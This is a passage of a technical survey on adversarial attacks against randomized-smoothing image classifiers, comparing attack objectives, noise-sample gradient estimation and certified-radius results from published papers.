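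Robey, Pappas and colleagues make a more general version of this argument in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). They study ordinary classifiers and adversarial training, in which a defender trains a network on the attacker's examples. The attacker usually maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. They argue that because this loss is an upper bound on the classification error, minimising it helps the defender, but maximising it may not cause any errors, so the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument.

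Their example concerns a single prediction. With ten classes, one perturbation might leave the correct class at 0.11, just ahead of the others at 0.10 or less. Another might leave it at 0.49, behind a wrong class at 0.51. The cross-entropy loss is 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an untargeted attack chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second changes the prediction. This failure requires at least three classes. Averaging the outputs before computing the loss doesn't prevent it, so it can also affect SmoothAdv. The failure at Q comes from averaging the losses and happens even with two classes.

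Robey and colleagues also say that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the error stays at zero. Because of the log K threshold, this is true for the cross-entropy of one prediction only if the number of classes can grow without limit, as it does in their example. A loss averaged over noise draws can do this even with two classes, so their warning applies more strongly to the average-loss attack than to the ordinary attacks they wrote about. Researchers have proved a related inconsistency theorem for attacks on randomised ensembles, which pick a network at random for each input.

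As a remedy, Robey and colleagues target each wrong class separately. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the margin, which is that class's score minus the correct class's score. The attacker then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin across all wrong classes. They prove that if the largest possible margin is positive, this perturbation is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists within the radius. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient ascent on a neural network cannot guarantee.

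On CIFAR-10, this attack lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained network to 43.6%, compared with 45.9% for an untargeted PGD attack. But it used 90 steps, ten for each wrong class, while PGD used 40, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. On nine stronger networks, its results were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps did equally well or very slightly better on all nine. These results favour attacking wrong classes one at a time, at least on networks without smoothing.

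For the guarantee to hold for a smoothed classifier, the attacker would have to compute the margin after combining the noise draws. The attack succeeds exactly when a wrong class has a larger share of the votes than the correct one. The difference between the two classes' averaged predictions is a differentiable substitute for the difference in vote share.

### Why a targeted attack on the average loss is different

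Jensen's inequality helps a targeted attacker, who minimises the average loss for a wrong class t. It gives two guarantees that neither Cohen and colleagues nor Salman and colleagues state, though the proofs are short. Let T = E[−log F_t] be this average loss, where F_t is the softmax output for class t on one draw of the noise.

**If T is below log 2 (about 0.69), the target has more than half of the averaged prediction.** By Jensen's inequality, E[F_t] is at least e^(−T), which is then more than one half. The outputs sum to one, so no other class can match the target.

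**If the target's average loss T is below (log 2)/2 (about 0.35), the target has a majority of the votes.** When the base classifier names another class on a draw, that class's output is at least as large as the target's. The two outputs sum to at most one, so the target's output is at most one half and its loss is at least log 2. The loss on the remaining draws is never negative, so T is at least log 2 times the share of draws on which the classifier names another class. If T is below (log 2)/2, that share is below one half.

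Both results hold for any number of classes. They apply to the true averages over the noise, so an attacker who estimates T from a sample must allow for sampling error.

Guaranteeing that the target wins the vote requires the stricter threshold of (log 2)/2, or about 0.35. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's output is 0.49 on six draws and 0.99 on four. Its average loss is 0.43 and its averaged prediction is 0.69, but it loses the vote by six to four. The threshold can't be any higher, because a target whose output is just under one half on half of the draws and almost one on the rest has an average loss barely above (log 2)/2 and only ties the vote.

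In the example with P and Q, targeting "dog" reverses the attacker's choice. The output for "dog" is one minus the output for "cat", so its average loss is 0.67 under P and 3.68 under Q. The attacker therefore chooses P, and since 0.67 is below log 2, the first guarantee applies. So targeting can determine whether the average-loss attack succeeds even with two classes, where it makes no difference to the averaged-prediction attack.

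The reversal happens because the targeted attack weights each draw by one minus the target's output, which equals s when there are two classes. The draws that most strongly favour the correct class therefore get the most weight, and those that already strongly favour the target get almost none. At Q, the attacker would try to change the eight draws that are classified correctly.

This can also be a fault, because the attacker may spend effort on draws it cannot win. Suppose one perturbation gives "dog" an output of 0.9 on six draws and 0.0001 on four, while another gives it 0.4 on all ten. The first wins the vote by six to four, but its average loss for "dog" is 3.75, compared with 0.92 for the second, which wins no votes. The targeted average-loss attack chooses the second and fails. A low targeted loss therefore proves that the attack has worked, but a high one does not rule out an adversarial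 example. An averaged-prediction attack would choose correctly here, since the averaged prediction for "dog" is 0.54 under the first perturbation and 0.40 under the second.

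## Why softmax confidence is an imperfect stand-in for votes

Averaging the softmax outputs before taking the loss stops a few badly misclassified draws from dominating an attack. But the deployed classifier counts votes, and each vote has equal weight whether the base classifier is 51% or 99% confident. A perturbation that leaves the vote unchanged can therefore score better under the averaged-prediction attack than one that changes it.

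In the table below, P is the successful perturbation from the previous section, and S and W are two new perturbations of the same cat picture.

| | P | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "cat" | 0.4 on six draws, 0.6 on four | 0.55 on six draws, 0.05 on four | 0.45 on six draws, 0.99 on four |
| Averaged prediction for "cat" | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Average loss | 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.48 |
| Votes for "dog" | 6 | 4 | 6 |

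The averaged-prediction attack chooses S, which fails because "cat" keeps six of the ten votes, even though P would have changed the outcome. The average-loss attack also chooses S here. With W, "dog" wins the vote although the averaged prediction still favours "cat" by two to one, so an attacker who judged success by the averaged prediction would wrongly reject W.

S comes closer to succeeding than Q did. At S, the s(1 − s) weights put 89% of the total weight on the six draws that "cat" still wins, compared with 42% in the average-loss attack, and two of those draws need to fall only from 0.55 to just under 0.50. The attack may still not take that step. Lowering the two draws to 0.49 removes 0.12 from the sum of the outputs. If the same step raised the four lost draws from 0.05 to 0.09, it would add 0.16, and the objective would get worse even though "dog" had gained two votes and lost none.

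Salman and colleagues found that attacking the averaged prediction also produces good adversarial examples for the vote. They scored their attacks on the vote, so their results include failures like S but do not separate them from other failures. *RS-Del* (2023), which smooths sequence classifiers by randomly deleting parts of the input, also replaces votes with averaged softmax scores when it adapts gradient attacks.

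### When the averaged prediction settles the vote

A large enough change in the averaged prediction does guarantee a changed vote. With two classes, the base classifier votes for "cat" only if its output for "cat" is at least one half. If "cat" has a vote share of p, its averaged prediction is therefore at least p/2. **An averaged prediction below 1/4 for the correct class forces its vote share below one half, so the attack has succeeded.**

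**In a targeted attack, an averaged prediction above 3/4 for the target guarantees it a majority of the votes, whatever the number of classes.** As the previous section showed, the target's output is at most one half whenever the base classifier votes for another class. If the target's vote share is q, its averaged prediction is at most q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2, which exceeds 3/4 only when q exceeds one half. Neither threshold can be relaxed. A target that only ties the vote can have an averaged prediction of almost 3/4.

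With two classes, an averaged prediction between 1/4 and 3/4 does not determine which class wins the vote. At S's value of 0.35, the vote share of "cat" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

The untargeted guarantee weakens quickly as classes are added. With K classes, a class can win a draw with an output of only 1/K, so the averaged prediction for the correct class must fall below 1/K² to guarantee that it loses the vote. That threshold is 0.01 for ten classes and one in a million for a thousand. The corresponding loss of the averaged prediction is 2 log K, twice the value that guarantees a change in the averaged prediction itself. On ImageNet, the targeted threshold of 3/4 is much more useful.

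Waiting for a guarantee also requires a larger perturbation. Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how fast vote shares can change, and it applies to averaged outputs too. Moving the averaged prediction from 1/2 to 1/4 therefore takes a further perturbation of at least 0.67σ, or 0.17 at σ = 0.25. An attacker can usually succeed with a smaller perturbation by counting votes on fresh noise draws every few steps and stopping when the winner changes.

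### Sharpening the softmax

Salman and colleagues describe a way to bring the softmax closer to a vote. The attacker multiplies every logit by a positive number β, called the inverse temperature, before applying softmax. The ordinary softmax has β = 1. As β grows, the largest output on each draw approaches one and the others approach zero, so the averaged prediction approaches the vote share. Some papers, including *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), use the temperature T = 1/β instead, so a low temperature has the same effect as a large β.

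Sharpening corrects the choice between S and P:

| Averaged prediction for "cat" | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β = 16 | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| P | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At β = 4 the attack still prefers S, but at β = 8 it prefers P.

But sharpening makes most draws stop contributing to the gradient. If s is the sharpened output, the weight on a draw's original log-odds gradient becomes β · s(1 − s), which is large only for draws that are nearly tied. With the ordinary softmax, draws with outputs of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.9 have weights of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 16, the first draw has about 150 times the weight of the second, and the third has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴. Normalising the gradient restores the step's length, but the step's direction depends on the few draws closest to a tie. If the network classifies an image confidently,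 the sample may contain no nearly tied draws.

Salman and colleagues expected a larger β to improve the best solution to the attacker's problem but make that solution harder to find. They left open whether it would strengthen the attack overall.

The closest thing to a test is in *MACER* (2020), where Zhai, Dan and colleagues trained networks without any attack by directly increasing a certified radius computed from averaged softmax outputs. They tried seven values of β on CIFAR-10 and measured the average certified radius of the resulting vote-counting classifiers, counting misclassified images as zero.

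| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average radius, σ = 0.25 | 0.513 | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.541 | 0.556 | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| Average radius, σ = 0.50 | 0.696 | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.579 |

Moderate sharpening helped a little, but the largest β did harm, especially at σ = 0.50. This fits the trade-off that Salman and colleagues described. However, this experiment used gradients to update the network's weights over many images, whereas an attacker changes one image while the weights stay fixed, so the best β for training may not be the best for an attack.

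Zhai and colleagues also say their result is similar to a "finding" in Salman and colleagues' appendix B that a larger β works better. But Salman and colleagues only raise the question there and report no such experiment. To deal with unstable training, Zhai and colleagues used a large β only in the part of the loss that rewards a larger radius. This remedy has no direct counterpart in an attack with a single objective.

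Two later papers bear on this question but don't answer it. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, combined Zhai and colleagues' method with training on SmoothAdv examples, but kept β at 16 throughout. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, attacked smoothed classifiers after replacing the vote with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds random numbers to the log-probabilities before applying a softmax with its own temperature. They did not report results for different temperatures.

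At a low temperature, the Gumbel-softmax selects each class with a probability equal to that class's softmax output, instead of always selecting the class with the largest output. Its average over many draws therefore approaches the averaged prediction, not the vote share, so lowering its temperature would not correct the choice between S and P. Nobody appears to have published an attack comparison that varies only β.

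### Logits and margins

A softmax output close to zero or one hardly responds to small changes in the logits. Because of this saturation, confidently classified draws can contribute little gradient to the averaged-prediction attack, even without sharpening. The averaged-logit attack avoids this problem by working with logits directly. With two classes, it lowers the mean log-odds of the correct class and gives every draw's log-odds gradient the same weight.

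Equal weights bring back a problem of the average-loss attack, because log-odds have no lower limit. Suppose the log-odds of "cat" are −30 on two draws and 4.6 on the other eight. "Dog" wins only two of the ten votes, but the mean is −2.3, so the attack ranks this case above P, whose mean is −0.08. It also ranks S, at −1.06, above P.

One remedy is to replace negative log-odds with zero before averaging, so that the attacker gets no further reward for a draw once "dog" has won it. Confidently correct draws keep their full weight. However, this clipped objective is 0.12 for S and 0.16 for P, so it still favors S, because it measures how far the remaining votes are from changing rather than how many remain. Starting from S, though, it would direct the attack only at the six draws that the attacker still needs.

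The evidence for averaged logits on smoothed networks comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether pushing an image towards a target class would make it look like that class to a person. Using an ImageNet network smoothed at σ = 0.50, they compared raising the target's mean logit with lowering the cross-entropy loss of the averaged prediction for the target. They thought the images made with logits looked more like the target class, so they used that objective for most of their work.

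The two attacks were compared on how the images looked, not on how often they changed the classifier's answer. The perturbations had a norm of 40, equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by about 26 brightness levels, which is far larger than in the usual attack tests. Both attacks used 300 steps and 20 noise draws, but the step size was 0.7 for logits and 2.0 for cross-entropy. The logit objective also ignored the other classes, so an attacker could improve it by raising all the logits equally, which changes no votes.

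A margin subtracts one class's score from another's, so it takes the competing class into account. Cullen and colleagues' attack shrinks the gap between the two largest averaged scores. This addresses the problem Robey and colleagues described, that with three or more classes, lowering the correct class's score does not put any particular rival ahead. Saturation remains because the scores still pass through a softmax on each draw. With two classes, a margin between averaged softmax outputs gives the same gradient direction as SmoothAdv. Cullen and colleagues also changed how the attack chooses its step sizes, so their comparisons with other attacks do not isolate the effect of the margin.

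The order of averaging also matters here. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, define a class's margin on each draw as its softmax output minus the largest output of any other class. They prove that the average margin is never more than the class's lead in the averaged prediction. A positive average margin therefore guarantees that the class leads, which is useful to a defender, but the class may still lead when the average margin is negative.

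For example, suppose the correct class has an output of 0.4 on every draw, while two wrong classes alternate, with one at 0.6 whenever the other is at 0. The correct class then receives no votes, and its average margin is −0.2. Yet the averaged prediction still favors it, with 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each wrong class.

### Certificates on averaged scores

Kaur et al. and Zhai et al. both prove that the usual formula for the certified radius holds when the two largest averaged outputs replace the two largest vote shares. But the resulting certificate applies to a different classifier, which returns the class with the largest averaged output. At W, with σ = 0.25, this certificate guarantees the answer "cat" within a radius of about 0.11, although the vote-counting classifier answers "dog" at W itself.

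Kumar and colleagues wanted certificates to reflect confidence because a class can win 95% of the votes, and so earn a large radius, even if its score is barely the highest in each vote. They compared softmax scores with certified radii for Cohen and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii, partly because a thousand classes share the total score. This is direct evidence that, in trained networks, confidence is a poor guide to vote margins across different unattacked images. However, a perturbation that lowers the score on one image may still tend to lower its vote share.

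They also found that the average score discards useful information. Suppose the correct class has an output of 0.55 on every draw. The average alone gives a radius of only 0.03 at σ = 0.25, because the worst network with that average outputs one for that class on 55% of the draws and zero on the rest. But if the output is exactly 0.55 on all possible draws, no perturbation can lower the average.

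Kumar and colleagues' certificate uses this by tracking how often the output exceeds each of several levels. The share of draws above any one level can fall no faster than a vote share can, and adding up these limits gives a lower bound on the average. Suppose the output is 0.9 on half the draws and 0.4 on the rest. At σ = 0.25, the average of 0.65 alone gives a radius of 0.10, while the two levels together guarantee that the average stays above one half out to 0.21. With two classes the vote is tied, so the ordinary certificate gives no radius. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on both datasets, using the distribution of scores certified noticeably more images than using the average alone.

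This bound limits how far SmoothAdv can lower its objective at a given perturbation size. If an attack gets close to the bound but the vote does not change, optimising the same objective better cannot help much, and the attacker needs a different objective or a larger perturbation.

Even with these certificates for averaged outputs, defenders still have reason to count votes. Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 networks both ways and found consistently larger radii when they counted votes. Part of the difference came from the looser confidence bound they used for averaged outputs, since a gap remained even when β was so large that the two classifiers were practically the same. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues still described the hard vote as a common choice, so attackers still have to deal with the mismatch between softmax confidence and votes.

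## Estimating the attack gradient from a limited number of noise samples

Every objective described so far is an average over all possible noise draws, but an attacker can sample only some of them. Each step of the attack therefore follows an estimate of the gradient, and a poor estimate can make a well-chosen objective look weak.

### The plug-in estimator

Salman and colleagues replace the average over all noise with the average over a sample, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. At each PGD step, the attacker does the following:

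1. Take m noise draws, ε₁ to εₘ.
2. Run the m noisy copies x + δ + εᵢ through the base classifier and record the softmax output sᵢ for the correct class on each.
3. Average these outputs.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the average as the loss.
5. Differentiate the loss with respect to δ.

The result is

−(∇s₁ + … + ∇sₘ) / (s₁ + … + sₘ)

The Python attack library torchattacks includes a version of SmoothAdv that averages the softmax outputs before taking the logarithm, with five noise draws per step by default. Taking the logarithm before averaging would turn it into the average-loss attack, so anyone with the code of an evaluation can quickly check which of the two it used.

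### Bias, and why the step length hides it

Salman and colleagues point out that their estimator is biased. Repeating the five steps at the same point and averaging the resulting gradients would not give the true gradient, however many repetitions the attacker used. The logarithm causes this bias because it makes the attacker divide by a random sum.

By Jensen's inequality, the sampled loss is also too high on average. The table shows its average value for the perturbations P and Q from the earlier example, where P changes the vote and Q does not. The noise draws are independent, with the same outputs and frequencies as in that example.

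| Noise draws m | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Q | 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With one draw, the average sampled loss equals the average loss, and as m grows it falls toward the loss of the averaged prediction. An attacker who drew fresh noise at every step and followed the raw gradient would therefore, on average, climb the average loss at m = 1 and come closer to climbing the SmoothAdv objective as m increased. In this example, two draws are enough for P to score higher than Q.

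The outer logarithm only rescales the gradient, and most attacks normalise the gradient, so the logarithm doesn't affect their steps. They take exactly the steps they would take to lower the average output directly, and the sampled gradient of that output is unbiased. The same is true of attacks that keep only the sign of each gradient coordinate, as the torchattacks version does.

However, normalising also makes every step the same length, even when the gradient is tiny. With one draw per step (m = 1), this cancels the weights 1 − s and s(1 − s) that distinguish the two attacks, and each draw moves the image one full step in the direction that lowers that draw's log-odds fastest. The weights matter only when a step combines the gradients of several draws.

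### Fixed noise or fresh noise

The attacker can use the same m noise samples throughout the attack or draw new ones at every step. Salman and colleagues kept the samples fixed while generating adversarial examples, then trained the network on the same noisy copies. Their intuition was that this helps to stabilise the attack, but they reported no comparison with fresh noise. Cohen and colleagues drew new noise at each step, as does torchattacks.

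If the noise draws stay fixed across steps, the sampled loss is a deterministic function of δ, so PGD can increase it steadily. But the perturbation it finds may work on those draws and few others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a noise draw at σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 14, and two noisy copies of the same image are about 20 apart. An attack radius of 0.5 is small by comparison, so a perturbation that causes one copy to be misclassified may not do the same for another.

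Fresh noise lets errors from different steps cancel. To see how much this could help, suppose that all the draws have gradients of equal length, that the average cosine of the angle between two of them is c, and that the gradients barely change during the attack. The average of m gradients then has a cosine with the true gradient of about

√(mc / (1 + (m − 1)c))

A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. If c is 0.05, an estimate from eight draws has a cosine of 0.54. An attacker who reuses the same noise repeats the same error at every step, so the final direction is no better than that. With fresh noise at each step, 20 steps use 160 draws, and the cosine of the final direction rises to about 0.94. This advantage is weaker in practice because real gradients change as the image moves. The value of c here is invented.

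Whichever method the attacker chooses, its success needs to be measured on new noise draws, because an attack that has adapted to its own draws will look better on them than on the ones the defender uses. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, used 100 noise draws to choose a perturbation size for each image and a separate 100 to measure accuracy.

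Repeated attempts on new noise can overstate an attack's success if the evaluator counts any single failure. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a randomised defence that can reject an input. Given enough attempts, it would probably reject even an unattacked image at least once. To keep attacks with many restarts from benefiting from this, the evaluation used a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack.

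Fixed noise is also the natural choice for attacking a defence that uses fixed noise. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares ordinary randomised smoothing with a deterministic version that resets the random seed before every prediction. Robust accuracy under PGD converged to the same value for both once the classifier used about five noisy copies. The paper concludes that the defence's measured robustness comes from combining several nearby predictions, not from unpredictable noise. This result concerns the number of copies the classifier uses, so it does not show that five draws give an attacker the strongest possible attack.

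### How the attack improved with more draws

To test the effect of m, Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with 20 PGD steps, using 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 noise draws to estimate each gradient. They classified each attacked image with PREDICT, using 100,000 draws. When that many votes are split between two classes, a share of about 50.5% is enough to avoid an abstention, so few of the attack's successes can have come from a vote that was merely close.

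With one noise sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than plain PGD, which attacks the base classifier and ignores the noise. SmoothAdv became stronger as the number of samples, m, increased, and measured accuracy moved closer to certified accuracy. The paper reports no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples, although 128 is the largest value it lists.

**With one draw (m = 1), putting the loss inside or outside the average gives the same objective, so the weak result at m = 1 can't show which is better.** The result is weak because the gradient is estimated from a single noisy copy. Plain PGD may do better because it takes its gradient at the image itself, the centre of the noisy copies, and so doesn't depend on one random draw. Salman and colleagues did not run the average-loss attack at each value of m, which would have separated the effect of the objective from the effect of sampling.

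Diminishing returns are what the formula above predicts. With c = 0.05, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient changes as follows:

| Noise draws m | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how well the gradients agree. The random part of the average is as large as the true gradient when m is (1 − c)/c, which is 19 for c = 0.05 but 99 for c = 0.01. A plateau at 128 draws on one group of networks therefore may not hold for others. It also may not hold at every noise level, because the published curves show only the highest accuracy at each radius among networks trained at four values of σ. For example, a change in how many draws the attack needs at σ = 1.00 might not show at radii where another network did better.

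The attack can also plateau without finding the best perturbation. More draws improve each gradient estimate, but they don't help if PGD is stuck in a poor region, 20 steps are too few, or the averaged prediction is a poor indicator of the vote.

At 128 draws, a 20-step attack requires 2,560 forward and backward passes through the network per image, much less computation than the 100,000 forward passes that PREDICT then used to check the result. Attacks inside a training loop run on every image in every epoch, so Salman and colleagues used at most eight draws there.

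*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) divides the samples differently, using Salman and colleagues' code with 16 draws per step and 100 steps, or 1,600 noisy copies per image. Taking many steps can make up for poor individual gradient estimates if the attack draws new noise at each step, but if it reuses the same 16 draws, extra steps only fit the perturbation more closely to them.

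### Estimating the gradient without differentiating the network

Stein's lemma lets the attacker do without the network's gradient, because the gradient of the averaged output equals the average of (ε/σ²) · F_c over the noise. The averaged output is an integral of F_c against the normal density centred at x + δ. Changing δ moves the centre, which changes the density at each point but not the value of F_c there. Differentiating the density with respect to its centre produces the factor ε/σ². Only the density is differentiated, so F_c does not have to be smooth and the lemma also covers votes.

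Averaging over m draws gives an unbiased estimate, which in theory is an advantage over the plug-in estimator. But Salman and colleagues found the attack using this method weak at every sample size they tried. They suspected high variance but gave no figures for it.

A normal noise vector ε in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so one term of the average, (ε/σ²) · F_c, has a length of about √d/σ when the output F_c is near one. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.25, that is about 222.

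The true gradient is far smaller. Salman and colleagues' proof of the certified radius implies that the gradient of a vote share p cannot be longer than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This bound is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.4/σ, or 1.6 in this case. A single term can be about 139 times as long as the gradient it estimates, and nearly all of its length is noise. Averaging m terms divides the noise by √m, so reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes 139², or roughly 19,000, draws.

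This rough figure combines the longest typical term with the largest possible gradient, which do not occur together. At a vote share of one half, about half of the terms are zero. As the vote share approaches one, almost every term has its full length, but the gradient shrinks. The table accounts for both effects. Its last column applies to an attacker who first subtracts the vote share p from each vote. This does not change the average, because the noise has mean zero.

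| Vote share p | Largest possible gradient | Draws for signal to equal noise | Same, after subtracting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 18,000 | 5,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 4.3 million | 43,000 |

These figures are best cases, since they assume the gradient is as large as the bound allows. σ cancels, so they do not depend on it, but they grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, the first entry in the third column becomes about 470,000.

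With 128 draws and a vote share of one half, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is at most about 0.11. Taking fresh noise over 20 steps could raise the cosine of the combined direction to 0.46 if the gradient stayed the same. This calculation supports Salman and colleagues' conjecture. It also suggests that subtracting the vote share, which their published formula does not do, is worth trying on confidently classified images, where it cuts the required number of draws a hundredfold.

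The plug-in estimator does better than the gradient-free estimator because it gets 3,072 derivatives per noise draw from a backward pass, rather than a single correct-class output from a forward pass. When the base classifier is linear and has two classes, the plug-in estimator finds the exact attack direction from one draw, while the gradient-free estimator still needs thousands of draws.

The plug-in estimator's advantage shrinks as the softmax becomes sharper and fewer noise samples contribute to the gradient. Sharpening does not make the gradient-free estimator's terms vanish. Its noise is high but predictable, whereas the noise of the plug-in estimator depends on the network.

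### Sample counts in other attacks

Few papers report how an attack changes with the number of random draws, and those that do mostly study other defences. The clearest example is *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025). Its defence places a small learned filter in front of an ImageNet classifier and chooses the filter at random, normally from a set of four, each time it processes an image. *DRIFT* trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which lowers c in the formula above.

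The attack on a vision transformer used PGD and averaged gradients over 5, 10 or 20 random passes per step. The table gives the percentage of images the model still classified correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by at most the stated amount.

| Largest change per pixel value | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
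| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

At 4/255, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, and the gain had not run out at 20. Yet Guesmi and Shafique used only five draws for their main adaptive tests, so those results make the defence look stronger than it is. If the filters are equally likely, five draws miss at least one of the four 77% of the time, and 20 draws miss one about 1% of the time. (An attacker could also run all four and avoid sampling altogether.)

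This is good evidence that too few draws can inflate measured robustness, but the numbers do not transfer to Gaussian smoothing, because this defence has a handful of random states instead of a continuous range and classifies each input with a single pass instead of a vote.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues also attacked classifiers that answer from one noisy copy of the input. Their attack on test images used 128 draws for each gradient. They used only eight in an attack that altered training images so that a network trained on them would do badly on ordinary images. They averaged the loss over the eight draws and kept the noise fixed for 20 steps. This attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the objection to averaging losses does not apply. They did not vary the number of draws, and their choice of eight is not evidence that eight are enough to attack a vote.

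*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports an earlier plateau. It builds perturbations using a diffusion model, a network that generates or cleans images by removing noise in stages, and tests whether they also fool other systems. Averaging over five random passes was substantially better than using one, but ten brought only marginal gains and took much longer, so the paper used five. Success on other systems also depends on how closely they resemble the one the attacker used, and extra passes do not change that resemblance.

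A similar limit applies when the defence is still random at test time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats an attack averaged over many random runs as a transfer attack, because the defence's prediction comes from a single run that the attacker has not seen. Averaging gave better gradients than a single run, but the averaged gradients correlated only slightly more with the gradient of a new run than the gradients of two single runs did with each other. By contrast, a smoothed classifier that counts 100,000 votes has little randomness left, so an attacker can gain more from a better estimate of the average.

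### Reducing the noise without more draws

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of gradient estimates in attacks on their defence, which applies random transformations to images. Among the attacks they compared, those with lower variance were more successful. The average-loss attack had the highest variance and was the weakest. Its sampled gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, but this did not help because the estimate was noisy and the average loss was the wrong objective.

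Their strongest attack used the margin between averaged logits, which had the lowest variance of the objectives they measured. It also reduced the influence of some of the network's layers on the gradient, which deliberately distorted the gradients but made them agree better. Finally, it used momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each new one. When each step uses fresh noise, momentum lets it draw on samples from earlier steps too.

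On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average-loss attack left accuracy at 71%. Changing the objective and the layer weights without adding momentum lowered it to 51%. Adding momentum alone lowered it to 23%, and making all three changes lowered it to 6%. In this experiment, how the attacker combined gradients across steps mattered more than the objective. If an evaluation changes both, its results don't show that moving the loss outside the average caused the whole improvement.

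None of this has yet produced a better gradient-free attack on smoothed classifiers, and no 2026 paper appears to offer a lower-variance estimator for them. Some recent work aims to raise the variance instead. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a defence that switches at random between two functions with nearly equal scores. An attacker who sees only scores may estimate a slope by moving the image a tiny distance μ and dividing the change in score by μ. If the defence switches functions between the two queries, the attacker also divides the difference between the functions by μ. A difference of 0.01 with μ = 0.001 adds an error of 10 to the estimated slope. The error averages to zero, but the attacker needs many more queries to estimate the slope accurately.

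## Published attacks on Gaussian-smoothed image classifiers

The best-known test of the average-loss attack is a single experiment by Cohen and colleagues. To see how close the certified radius comes to the distance of the nearest adversarial example, they searched around each image within a radius proportional to its certified radius. Other researchers have since used the result as evidence on a different question, whether the average loss is a poor objective.

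### The average-loss attack on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25, with the 50-layer network ResNet-50 as its base. For each image, they first ran CERTIFY with α = 0.01. If it returned the correct class and a radius R, they searched for an adversarial example within 1.5R and within 2R. Each search took 20 steps of length 0.1 with 1,000 noise draws per step, or 20,000 noisy copies in all. The searches succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

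On a linear two-class network, a perfect attack would succeed on every image at both distances. For other networks, each success shows how close the network comes to the worst case behind the certificate. In that case, Φ⁻¹ of the correct class's vote share falls at the fastest possible rate, 1/σ per unit of distance. To change the answer, an attacker must bring this value from at least R/σ down to zero or below. Doing so within 2R requires at least half the maximum rate on average, and doing so within 1.5R requires at least two-thirds. On 53% of the images, the attack found a direction in which the value fell at an average of at least half the maximum rate. For those images, the certified radius is at least half the true distance to a changed answer.

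The attack's failures on the other 47% of images are harder to interpret. There may have been no adversarial example within 2R, or the attack may have missed one for reasons unrelated to the average loss.

One such reason is the fixed step length, which limits the total movement to 2.0 and so made the search least thorough on the images with the largest certificates. With CERTIFY's usual 100,000 votes, the largest radius it can certify at these settings is about 0.98, so 2R can be as large as 1.96. On an image with that radius, the attack reaches the edge of the permitted region only if nearly every step points the same way. On an image with R = 0.2, it can reach the edge in four steps and use the other sixteen to improve the direction.

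The attack was also untargeted, so it lowered the correct class's score without choosing which of the dataset's thousand classes to raise instead. Noisy gradients are a less likely cause of failure, since the attack used 1,000 noise draws per step, nearly eight times the most Salman and colleagues used.

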